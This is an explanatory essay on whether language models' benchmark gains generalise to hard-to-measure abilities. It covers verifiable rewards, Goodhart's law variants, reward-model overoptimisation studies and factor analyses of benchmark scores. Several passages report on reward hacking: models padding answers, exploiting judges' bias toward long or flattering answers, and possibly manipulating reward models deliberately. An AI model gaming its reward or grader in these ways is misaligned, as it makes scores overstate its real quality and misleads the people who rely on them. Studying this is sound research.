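# Whether gains on measurable benchmarks generalise to hard-to-measure abilities in language models

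## What benchmarks measure, what they miss, and why it matters for forecasts

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions, write programs and draft reports. Developers and outside evaluators compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might be a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers, or a collection of software bugs with tests that a correct repair must pass. Scores have risen very fast since 2024. But much of what people want from the models, such as good prose or sound judgement about which research problem deserves a year of someone's time, has no score that is easy to obtain, reliable and agreed. Whether these hard-to-measure abilities improve along with benchmark scores, and by how much, is an open question, and much planning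 about AI depends on guesses at the answer.

In June 2026, *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that AI systems are taking over more and more of the work of developing AI. Its public evidence comes from benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of real bug reports from open-source software, models went from low single digits to near-perfect scores in two years. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results, they went from about 20% to near the ceiling in fifteen months. Favaro and Clark thought such trends were unlikely to stall. They wrote that every capability Anthropic can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including some that feel "squishier", such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks.

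Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, disagreed. He replied that models do improve quickly at verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check, but that less of the gain carries over to other tasks, where performance may level off at a lower level.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Anthropic's claim covers only what the company can measure, so it could be true even if some unmeasured ability had not improved. The "squishier" examples also come from software work, where the company's data are richest. The open-ended tasks were programming sessions, and a Claude model judged which of them had succeeded. Favaro and Clark also reported large gaps in models' choice of goals. They said people still have the advantage in research taste, which means knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. They think models may learn this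 too, as they learned to explain jokes after failing at it for a time, and they cite an early test of research judgement in support. Neither side denies a gap, but they disagree about what will become of it.

The phrase "the same curve" also conflates whether a score and an ability rise together with how much the ability rises for each point of score. Ord can accept that they rise together and still hold that the ability rises by less. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argued that benchmark scores are only ordinal. A model that outscores another is probably better at the underlying ability too, but the scores don't show by how much, just as finishing places in a race don't show the distances between runners. At any point on any benchmark, Lewis wrote, "one small step in score could mean a giant leap for capability", or the reverse. If Lewis is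 right, a rising score is decent evidence that the ability is improving but poor evidence of how fast.

### Why developers train on tasks that a program can check

Training a language model has two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast stock of mostly human text. This pulls the model towards the human performance it imitates. Post-training then shapes the model for use. Since OpenAI introduced its o1 models in September 2024, developers have relied heavily at this stage on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For each of a great many problems, the model writes out reasoning that ends in an answer, and a program checks the answer against a key or runs tests on the code. The training procedure then makes similar reasoning more likely if the answer passes and less likely if it fails.

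Automatic checks are attractive because they cost less than human grading. Helen Toner explained in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that when a person has to grade every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts during training as the developer can pay graders for, and harder tasks need graders who are scarcer. With an automatic check, the main constraint is computing power instead. Automatic checks also help after training, since a user can have the model attempt a problem many times and keep whichever attempt passes.

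Computing power is still a real constraint. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* used benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that a developer typically needs 10,000 times more computation in reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more when the model answers. Ord attributes the rapid early gains to the very low starting level of this training, and argues that similarly large increases in it would soon be impractical. No general slowdown has followed so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and listed reinforcement learning among the drivers of progress that were still working in October 2026.

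When no program can check an answer, developers can use a reward model. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, a separate model learns to predict those preferences, and its score for a whole answer serves as the reward. Developers can instead ask an existing language model, called a model judge, to grade the answer. Either method can score a condolence letter or a legal memo, which no set of tests can do, but the score is a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. Toner cautions that a model judge's grade is not guaranteed to track correctness or expert opinion, and that developers have to find out by trial whether it does, one type of problem at a time. The same caution applies to reward models.

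Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned the advantage of checkable work into a general rule. Many tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei, an AI researcher, listed five conditions that make a task verifiable in the relevant sense:

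1. Objective truth: people agree on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions to one problem by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Calling this a law overstates Wei's evidence, which is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. Wei also observed that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet every condition on the list except continuous reward, and that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. The properties that make a task a convenient test are thus nearly the same as those that make it convenient training material. Benchmarks are therefore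 a sample of the things people want done that is skewed towards those easiest to train models on. A steady rise across fifty benchmarks could come entirely from tasks of this kind.

Anything outside the sample has to improve in some other way. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post that this improvement has to come from the "neural net magic of generalization", which he implied is not assured, or from weaker means such as imitation.

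### What makes a task hard to measure

Whether a task is verifiable depends on how a grader could check an answer, not on whether the task has a single right answer. Toner gave two examples of the difference. Whether a certain reaction pathway will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but a chemist must run the experiment to learn it. A poem that has to satisfy a list of formal constraints has no single correct version, yet anyone can quickly check whether a given poem satisfies them. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay of May 2026, calls tasks that are hard to evaluate "fuzzy" and separates two sources of fuzziness. The goal may be unclear, or it may be clear but hard to tell whether it has been achieved.

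Evaluators have begun to test models on such work. On November 20, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

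The obstacles to measurement fall into at least five kinds. The table sets them beside a verifiable task for comparison.

| Obstacle | The grader's difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None (verifiable task) | A program can check any answer at once | A completed sudoku (Wei) |
| Costly to check | A careful person could settle the matter, but only with a great deal of labour | Whether every statement in an essay is true (Wei) |
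| Slow to resolve | The answer arrives after months or years | Whether a new diet benefits the general population (Wei) |
| Dependent on taste | Good judges recognise quality but cannot reduce it to a rule | Whether a logo is well designed (Toner) |
| No agreed standard | Competent judges differ over what counts as good | How strong a philosophical argument is (Newsroom America) |
| Badly specified | Nobody has yet settled what success would be | What a team should build next quarter (Anthropic) |

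These obstacles have different remedies, so it is risky to say that hard-to-measure abilities lag as if they were all one thing. When checking is expensive, a developer can spend more, at least up to a point. Wei noted that preparation can also help, because each check is easy once someone has written an answer key or a thorough set of tests. When results are slow to arrive, the developer can wait for them or use old cases whose outcomes are known. It can grade a model on last year's business forecasts today, provided that the model has not seen how they turned out. These remedies do little for matters of taste or for fields without a common standard. There the developer needs a judge, and the training can be no better than the judge. Even a judge has no clear standard for grading a badly specified task, because deciding what to aim for is part of the work. Some of the most valued work meets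 several of these obstacles at once. The choice of a research direction, for example, is slow to prove right, depends on taste and usually starts from a vague brief.

The boundary between verifiable and unverifiable tasks also moves as models improve. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 models, spanning three years of development, tried to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest models came nowhere near a right result, so an automatic check would have found nothing to score, and anyone judging by those models would have thought the task unverifiable. Finer measurement showed that an ability which seemed to appear suddenly had been growing along a predictable trend, visible years earlier. The experiment covered only one task, which had a correct result to reproduce, so it cannot show that taste works the same way, but it does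 give a reason to distrust yes-or-no verdicts. METR's exercise in designing evaluations produced nothing its staff could use, but according to Newsroom America, the best recent models, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached a level that METR called "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The speed of that improvement is much harder to tell because METR has few judgement tasks, as Faisal (2026) pointed out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

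### Why forecasts depend on spillover

Toner thought the outlook for AI depended on two questions: where, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how far gains in the graded areas will carry over to other tasks. Researchers use the term "transfer" for improvement on kinds of tasks that the training did not include. Toner saw signs of transfer. Models pretrained on more computer code did better at reasoning problems with no code in them, and reasoning models had picked up habits, such as noticing a mistake and going back, that should be useful almost anywhere. Toner guessed that automatic grading would cover only a small proportion of what people want from AI, but that transfer would be strong enough for small, hand-made training sets to cover the rest.

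Forecasters can watch automatic grading spread, because a field that gets it soon gets a benchmark too. Spillover to abilities that can't be graded this way is harder to observe, so a forecaster who extends a benchmark trend to those abilities has to assume how large the spillover is, whether or not they say so.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a forecast extrapolated from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In January 2026 the leading model had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 in case the trend had steepened. By early March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence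 interval from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra already thought the forecast too cautious. Forecasters put a lot of weight on this measure. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

Time horizons partly answer Lewis's complaint, since hours of human work are at least a unit. But those hours measure only the kind of work in the test. *Benchmarking Real Work* gives the trend little weight because long software projects contain more fuzzy tasks than short ones, and existing evaluations include too few fuzzy tasks.

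The same benchmark record is compatible with three different forecasts for ordinary, messier work. Suppose that the horizon on benchmark tasks doubles every four months, the recent rate that Anthropic cites, and that the horizon on messy work is 32 times shorter today. If the ratio stays at 32, messy work is five doublings behind, and a forecaster can correct for this by adding 20 months to every date. If the horizon on messy work instead doubles every eight months, then in two years it grows 8-fold while the benchmark horizon grows 64-fold. The ratio rises to 256, and no fixed delay will correct the forecast. If the horizon on messy work levels off, as Ord suspects it may, models will never reach some of the forecast horizons.

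A ratio of that size is plausible. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's, and argued that the gap is growing.

Forecasters have also erred by assuming too little spillover. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving an open problem of Millennium Prize stature by December 2027. In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, and had already solved hundreds of other open problems. This is strong evidence against a sharp line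 between answering test questions and finding something new, but weaker evidence about taste, because mathematicians can check even an original proof.

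## Why a score and the ability behind it can come apart

Goodhart's law is the best-known reason to doubt that a benchmark score will keep tracking an unmeasured ability. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to benchmarks. A benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with the ability behind them, and that correlation weakens when developers train on data containing the test items, publish only their best results or tune a model to its raters' preferences.

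Stated this way, Goodhart's law gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It covers cases where every gain slightly overstates the improvement in ability, as well as cases where raising the score does actual harm. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which lead to quite different expectations about a model whose score is rising.

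### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a score is ability plus random error, choosing the highest scorer also selects for lucky error. Suppose a developer has many candidate versions of a model, with true success rates near 70% that vary by a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Testing each version on 500 questions adds random error of about the same size. A version that scores 6 points above the average is then, on average, only 3 points better. When ability and error both follow normal distributions, the expected share of the excess that is real equals the variance of ability divided by the sum of the variances of ability and error. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this affects every inexact measure. It is also fairly benign, because the higher scorer is still the better choice. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), which covers problems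 facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, this seems the easiest variant to overcome, since Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much to discount the score.

Extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation carries a model outside the range where anyone has observed the relation between proxy and goal, is harder to correct for. For example, longer answers may nearly always be better among those people have rated, so a reward model trained on those ratings scores longer answers higher. A language model trained hard against that reward model will write longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention seeing optimised models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Score and ability rise together at first, then ability levels off or falls. The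 earlier data may contain no warning of this, because they come from the range where the relation held.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but raising the proxy does not improve the goal. Length can fail in this way too, because informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a training run that rewarded a legal reasoning model for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed flat. Training pushed the surface features so far that the answers hit the length limit. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03, and the correlation between them was near zero.

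Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. A leaderboard's operator wants to rank models by quality, but a company wants its own model to rank first. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare their answers, and its operator allowed a few companies to test several versions privately and submit only their preferred version's score. In simulations reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Trials on the live site confirmed that a company could gain an advantage this way even when its versions were identical. The extra points come from chance, as in regressional Goodhart, but here a company exploits chance deliberately. How far the score departs from quality then depends on the second party's incentives and ingenuity, so a benchmark's past reliability is a poor guide to its future reliability.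 The second party could also be the model itself. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their results might no longer hold once models could.

### What a correlation can hide

Correlations between scores and abilities can mislead even if nobody has optimised for the scores. A correlation shrinks when the range of scores is narrow. If a comparison includes only leading models, which all score high, their benchmark scores may barely predict which one experts prefer, even if the benchmark still measures something useful.

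Let *r* be the correlation between score and ability across all models, and let *u* be the spread of scores among the leading models divided by the spread across all of them. The correlation among the leading models is then

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The formula follows from adding up variances. If the variance of ability across all models is 1, differences in score account for r² of it and everything else accounts for 1 − r². Among the leading models, the standard deviation of scores is only *u* times as large, so differences in score account for r²u², while everything else still accounts for 1 − r². The new correlation is the square root of the score's share of the new total variance.

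With r = 0.8 and u = 0.3, the score's contribution falls from 0.64 to about 0.058, while the contribution from everything else stays at 0.36. The correlation therefore drops to about 0.37, even though each extra point of score still corresponds to the same increase in ability.

Psychologists have long met this problem in personnel selection, where an employer who hires by a test can observe the job performance only of people who did well on it. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* reverses the formula to correct for this, and applying the correction to 0.37 recovers the original 0.8. According to Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, the correction requires that ability rise with score in a straight line, that the scatter around the line be even, and that the score alone decide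 which cases are in the group. Le and Schmidt (2006) note that selection is almost always indirect, which violates the last condition.

Language models are also selected indirectly. People compare the leading models because their developers spent heavily on them or because customers use them, and both facts correlate imperfectly with any one benchmark score. Indirect selection generally weakens the correlation between score and ability less than selection on the score itself. If score, ability and budget all correlate with one another at 0.5 and follow normal distributions, keeping the half of the models with the highest scores cuts the correlation between score and ability to 0.33, while keeping the half with the largest budgets cuts it only to 0.41. The correction's assumption of a straight-line relation between score and ability is harder to justify, because the dispute is about whether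 that relation bends at the top. Selection could therefore explain a weak correlation among leading models even if the benchmark still works, but the correction can't establish that it does.

A high correlation can lead to the opposite mistake. For example, a benchmark score might rise by 10 points from each generation of a model to the next, over three generations, while a hidden ability rises by 8 points and then by 3 on its own hypothetical scale.

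| Generation | Score | Hidden ability | Ability gained per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | |
| 2 | 60 | 58 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 70 | 61 | 0.3 |

The two columns of results have a correlation of about 0.97, even though the gain in ability per point of score has fallen by more than half. If a fourth generation added 10 more points of score but only one point of ability, the correlation across all four would still be about 0.93.

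A correlation measures how closely the points lie to a rising straight line, but not how steep that line is. Dividing every gain in ability by ten would leave the correlation unchanged. A rank correlation is even less sensitive to the size of the gains, since it equals exactly 1 if each generation improves on both measures, however slightly. Almost any two quantities that rise over time will therefore correlate strongly, and a reported correlation of 0.9 between a benchmark and expert judgements is compatible with very little transfer.

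Anyone who argues for transfer from such data should report the slope, and report it separately for the newest models. In the example, a single line through all three generations has a slope of 0.55 and gives a forecast of about 67 for ability when the score reaches 80. Continuing at the latest rate gives 64. Unlike the correlation, the slope doesn't change when models are selected by their score, as long as the relation is linear. But Lewis's argument about ordinal scores implies that a slope requires a unit of ability, and nobody has an agreed unit for good prose or research taste.

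### What optimisation does to an imperfect proxy

The most influential measurements of a proxy failing under optimisation come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. They studied how the true quality of a model's answers changes as optimisation raises the answers' scores from a reward model. Human ratings on the necessary scale would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of human judgement. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model, then trained smaller reward models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to use as proxies.

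They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score serves as the reward. To express the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it began. For best-of-*n* this equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when a thousand answers compete. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the gold score *R* followed these curves:

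- Best-of-*n*: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later loss. On the best-of-*n* curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to successfully predict results with up to 60,000.

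Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the answers move away from those the proxy was trained on. Noise in the proxy (regressional Goodhart) would, by itself, only slow the gold score's rise. Using a larger proxy or training it on more data reduced the problem. A larger language model gained less from the same proxy but overoptimised by about the same amount.

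They also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the optimisation into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh ratings, should add βd log k to the final gold score. The benefit comes entirely from reducing the later loss, so the discount due to noise remains. Developers who regularly replace their graders and benchmarks may get some of the same benefit, though how much would have to be measured.

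Later work has found that the gold score also rises and then falls in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the same pattern when the reward comes from a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. In a run on medical questions, the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the model was worse than at step 240. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

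More ratings help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score the proxies could achieve grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only about 40% over that 500-fold range. Their theory also implies that further optimisation stops helping once the KL divergence passes roughly log M, and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. If this carries over to human ratings, which they did not test, buying more opinions about prose or legal memos is an expensive way to improve a model's writing.

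All these experiments optimise a model directly against the score. Developers usually don't do that with a public benchmark, though they may train on similar tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats optimisation for benchmarks and for reward models as similar in structure but doesn't claim that they share a single cause, which seems suitably cautious. Gao's curves show that a proxy and a goal can diverge after agreeing for a long time, but they can't be used to predict when that would happen for a benchmark.

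### Why the shape of the error matters

Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model, hoping that a model that stays close to it cannot do much damage by exploiting errors in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that whether this works depends on the tails of the error's distribution, meaning how often extreme values occur. The error here is the proxy reward minus the answer's true value. A normal distribution has light tails, so extreme values are rare enough to neglect. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, extreme values are uncommon but frequent enough to dominate an average.

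If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and there is no upper limit on how valuable an answer can be, then relaxing the penalty lets true value grow without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while remaining almost indistinguishable from the original model and no more useful. For example, if a few bizarre answers mistakenly receive a reward of 10,000, a model that gives one of them once in a thousand answers gains 10 points of average reward and otherwise behaves as before. The penalty barely increases, as long as the original model already gave such answers occasionally.

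The same contrast appears when one selects the answers with the highest scores. If the error has light tails, a very high score usually combines a good answer with an error in its favour, whereas with heavy tails it usually comes from one extreme error, and the answer is no better than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of the goal, the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the top scorers. The highest-scoring answers are then worse choices than those that score slightly lower.

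Kwa and colleagues tested whether real errors are heavy-tailed by examining two open reward models on random text and answers from a Llama model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, and a search for inputs with extreme rewards found little that a model could exploit. These results are mildly reassuring, but they don't explain the downturn that Gao and colleagues measured, which light-tailed independent errors should not have produced. Kwa and colleagues think the downturn occurred because errors depend on the quality of the answer. They describe a hypothetical grader that makes no error on very good or very bad answers and large errors in both directions on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but as the required score keeps rising, the answers that meet it are nearly all mediocre ones that the grader overrated.

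Model judges make more systematic errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, noise and a set of biases, including biases towards long or flattering answers. A model can learn to write such answers, so training will exploit these errors even if they have thin tails. RLVR with a pass-or-fail check is safer in one respect, because its reward has a ceiling, which rules out the unlimited errors behind catastrophic Goodhart. But the check can still pass bad answers, and training will make those answers more common.

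### How scoring loses information

Part of the gap between scores and abilities comes from how scores are calculated, before any optimisation. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) asked why the loss, the error that pretraining reduces, falls predictably as developers use more computation, while scores on particular tests do not rise predictably. They traced each step in calculating the scores of five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

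A model assigns a probability to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. The evaluator then rescales the probabilities of the listed options so that they add up to 1, and marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the original probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. After rescaling, that was true of only 40%. Marking the answers right or wrong lowered the figure again.

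Accuracy on a multiple-choice question also depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four choices. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model gets the question right. If one wrong option has all 0.6, the model gets the question wrong, although its confidence in the correct answer is the same. Averaging over many questions does not cancel these effects, because a shift of probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them can overtake the correct one. To predict accuracy, a forecaster must therefore predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as that of the correct one.

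The models in this study had at most 13 billion parameters, and the mechanism is specific to multiple-choice tests. But results elsewhere are also inconsistent. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data and found that task performance closely followed a linear law in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

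Better measures can make benchmark accuracy more predictable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an attempt to use the first 80,000 steps of a training run to predict a model's benchmark accuracy at the end of the run, after 1.4 million steps. Proxies tailored to each task gave better predictions than either loss or computation. A jagged benchmark curve is therefore weak evidence that the ability behind it is growing in jumps, and a smooth trend in loss does not guarantee a smooth trend in the abilities people want from the model.

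### The case for expecting both to rise

There is also good theoretical reason to expect a score and an ability to rise together, because they may share a cause. A developer who improves a model's grasp of language and the world will probably raise both its benchmark scores and its usefulness at work that no benchmark covers, even if neither directly affects the other. A shared cause would also produce a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in benchmark scores.

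Pretraining offers some evidence for such a cause. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports research finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, even when they differ in size and architecture, provided that they were trained on the same data. If so, lowering the loss improves many abilities together, including ones nobody tested. The same-data condition is a serious limitation because developers change their data constantly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that post-training can change performance substantially with no change in pretraining computation, and developers can aim post-training at particular kinds of task.

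David Manheim, who helped classify the ways proxies fail, agrees that loss is clearly different from the abilities people care about. But Manheim finds it surprising that the two are still so correlated, given how hard developers have optimised loss. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks Goodhart's law predicts that the correlation will soon collapse. Developers have strong commercial reasons to notice if a model with better scores is no more useful, and they can then change course.

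Strengthening a shared cause can improve both the score and the ability while weakening the correlation between them. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose students take two tests. If the teacher trains everyone in general test-taking skills, scores may rise on both tests. The remaining differences between students then come from other things, so the correlation between the tests is likely to fall. Similarly, if all the leading developers have raised the shared cause to about the same level, the remaining differences among their models may be mostly noise and specialisation. The correlation among those models would then be weak, just as it would be if the benchmark were useless.

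Suppose that general improvement adds *g* points to a benchmark score and *kg* to a hidden ability, while training that helps only with the benchmark adds *s* points to the score and nothing to the ability. The ability gained per point of score is then *kg*/(*g* + *s*). In the example of three generations, this ratio fell from 0.8 to 0.3. If *k* was 1 throughout, general improvement would have supplied 8 of the first 10 points and only 3 of the next 10, because the developer had moved its effort towards the benchmark. But general improvement could equally have supplied 8 points both times while *k* fell from 1 to 0.375, because the ability had become harder to improve. The developer could reverse a change in effort by training differently, whereas a fall in *k* might persist however it trained the model.

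Neither theory nor the experiments on reward models supply values for *g*, *s* or *k*, which are likely to differ between fields such as legal analysis and fiction. Gao's α and β change with the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. The gold judge was also a model, so the curves leave out any gap between what raters prefer and what people need. The mathematics doesn't determine how much, if at all, research judgement will improve with the next ten-point gain on a coding benchmark.

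## What the statistics of benchmark scores show

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research institute Epoch AI, compares how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test does.

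If gains on one test come with gains on nearly every other, they may also come with gains in abilities nobody has tested. How much we can trust this inference depends on why the scores are correlated, which is hard to determine from the scores alone.

### How researchers look for a general factor

Analyses usually start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the first component accounts for most of the variance, a single number per model nearly reproduces the table.

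Suppose that *p* benchmarks, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, all correlate with one another at *r*. The first component then weights them equally, and its share of the total variance is

share = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p

Twelve benchmarks that correlate at 0.79 would give a share of about 81%. The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. If *r* is 0.5, the share is 62.5% for four benchmarks but 51% for forty, so percentages from studies with different numbers of benchmarks are not directly comparable.

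Factor analysis, a closely related method, splits each score into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark, including noise, and models only the shared part. With either method, the researcher must decide how many dimensions to keep. A widely used rule, parallel analysis, keeps a dimension only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding dimension normally would in a table of random numbers of the same size.

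Psychologists developed these methods to study people. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed "general intelligence" as the reason. The first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Psychologists still dispute whether this component reflects a single mental capacity or summarises many overlapping ones.

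Early studies of language models disagreed about the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three across 29 models and 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, 2023) reported a strong general factor among 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Some of the disagreement comes from the rule used to decide how many factors to keep, but nearly all the studies find one large factor.

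### What one number captures and what it misses

Epoch AI publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its article *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, which covered 39 benchmarks at the time. The first component explained about half the variance. It weighted all the benchmarks positively and fairly evenly, although they ranged from graduate-level science questions to software repair.

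The second component was much smaller and was borderline significant under parallel analysis. Its weights were positive for tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out a long task, and negative for vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI models. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and thought it matched Anthropic's known priorities. The result is suggestive, but many models had not taken every test, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they were.

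Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, fixed the hypotheses before starting the analysis. The data came from a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which gives every model the same tests. Zhu kept twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration. Zhu did not fill in missing scores, and the main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

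Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the total variance, close to what the formula above implies. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first explained 74.5% of the common variance. Parallel analysis supported keeping only one factor.

Four of the twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid work. They include GDPval, which rates models by comparing their finished work in pairs, and a test of multi-step banking tasks. Of the twelve, these four most resemble hard-to-measure work. They did not form their own factor, as they should have if professional work required a separate ability, and they correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

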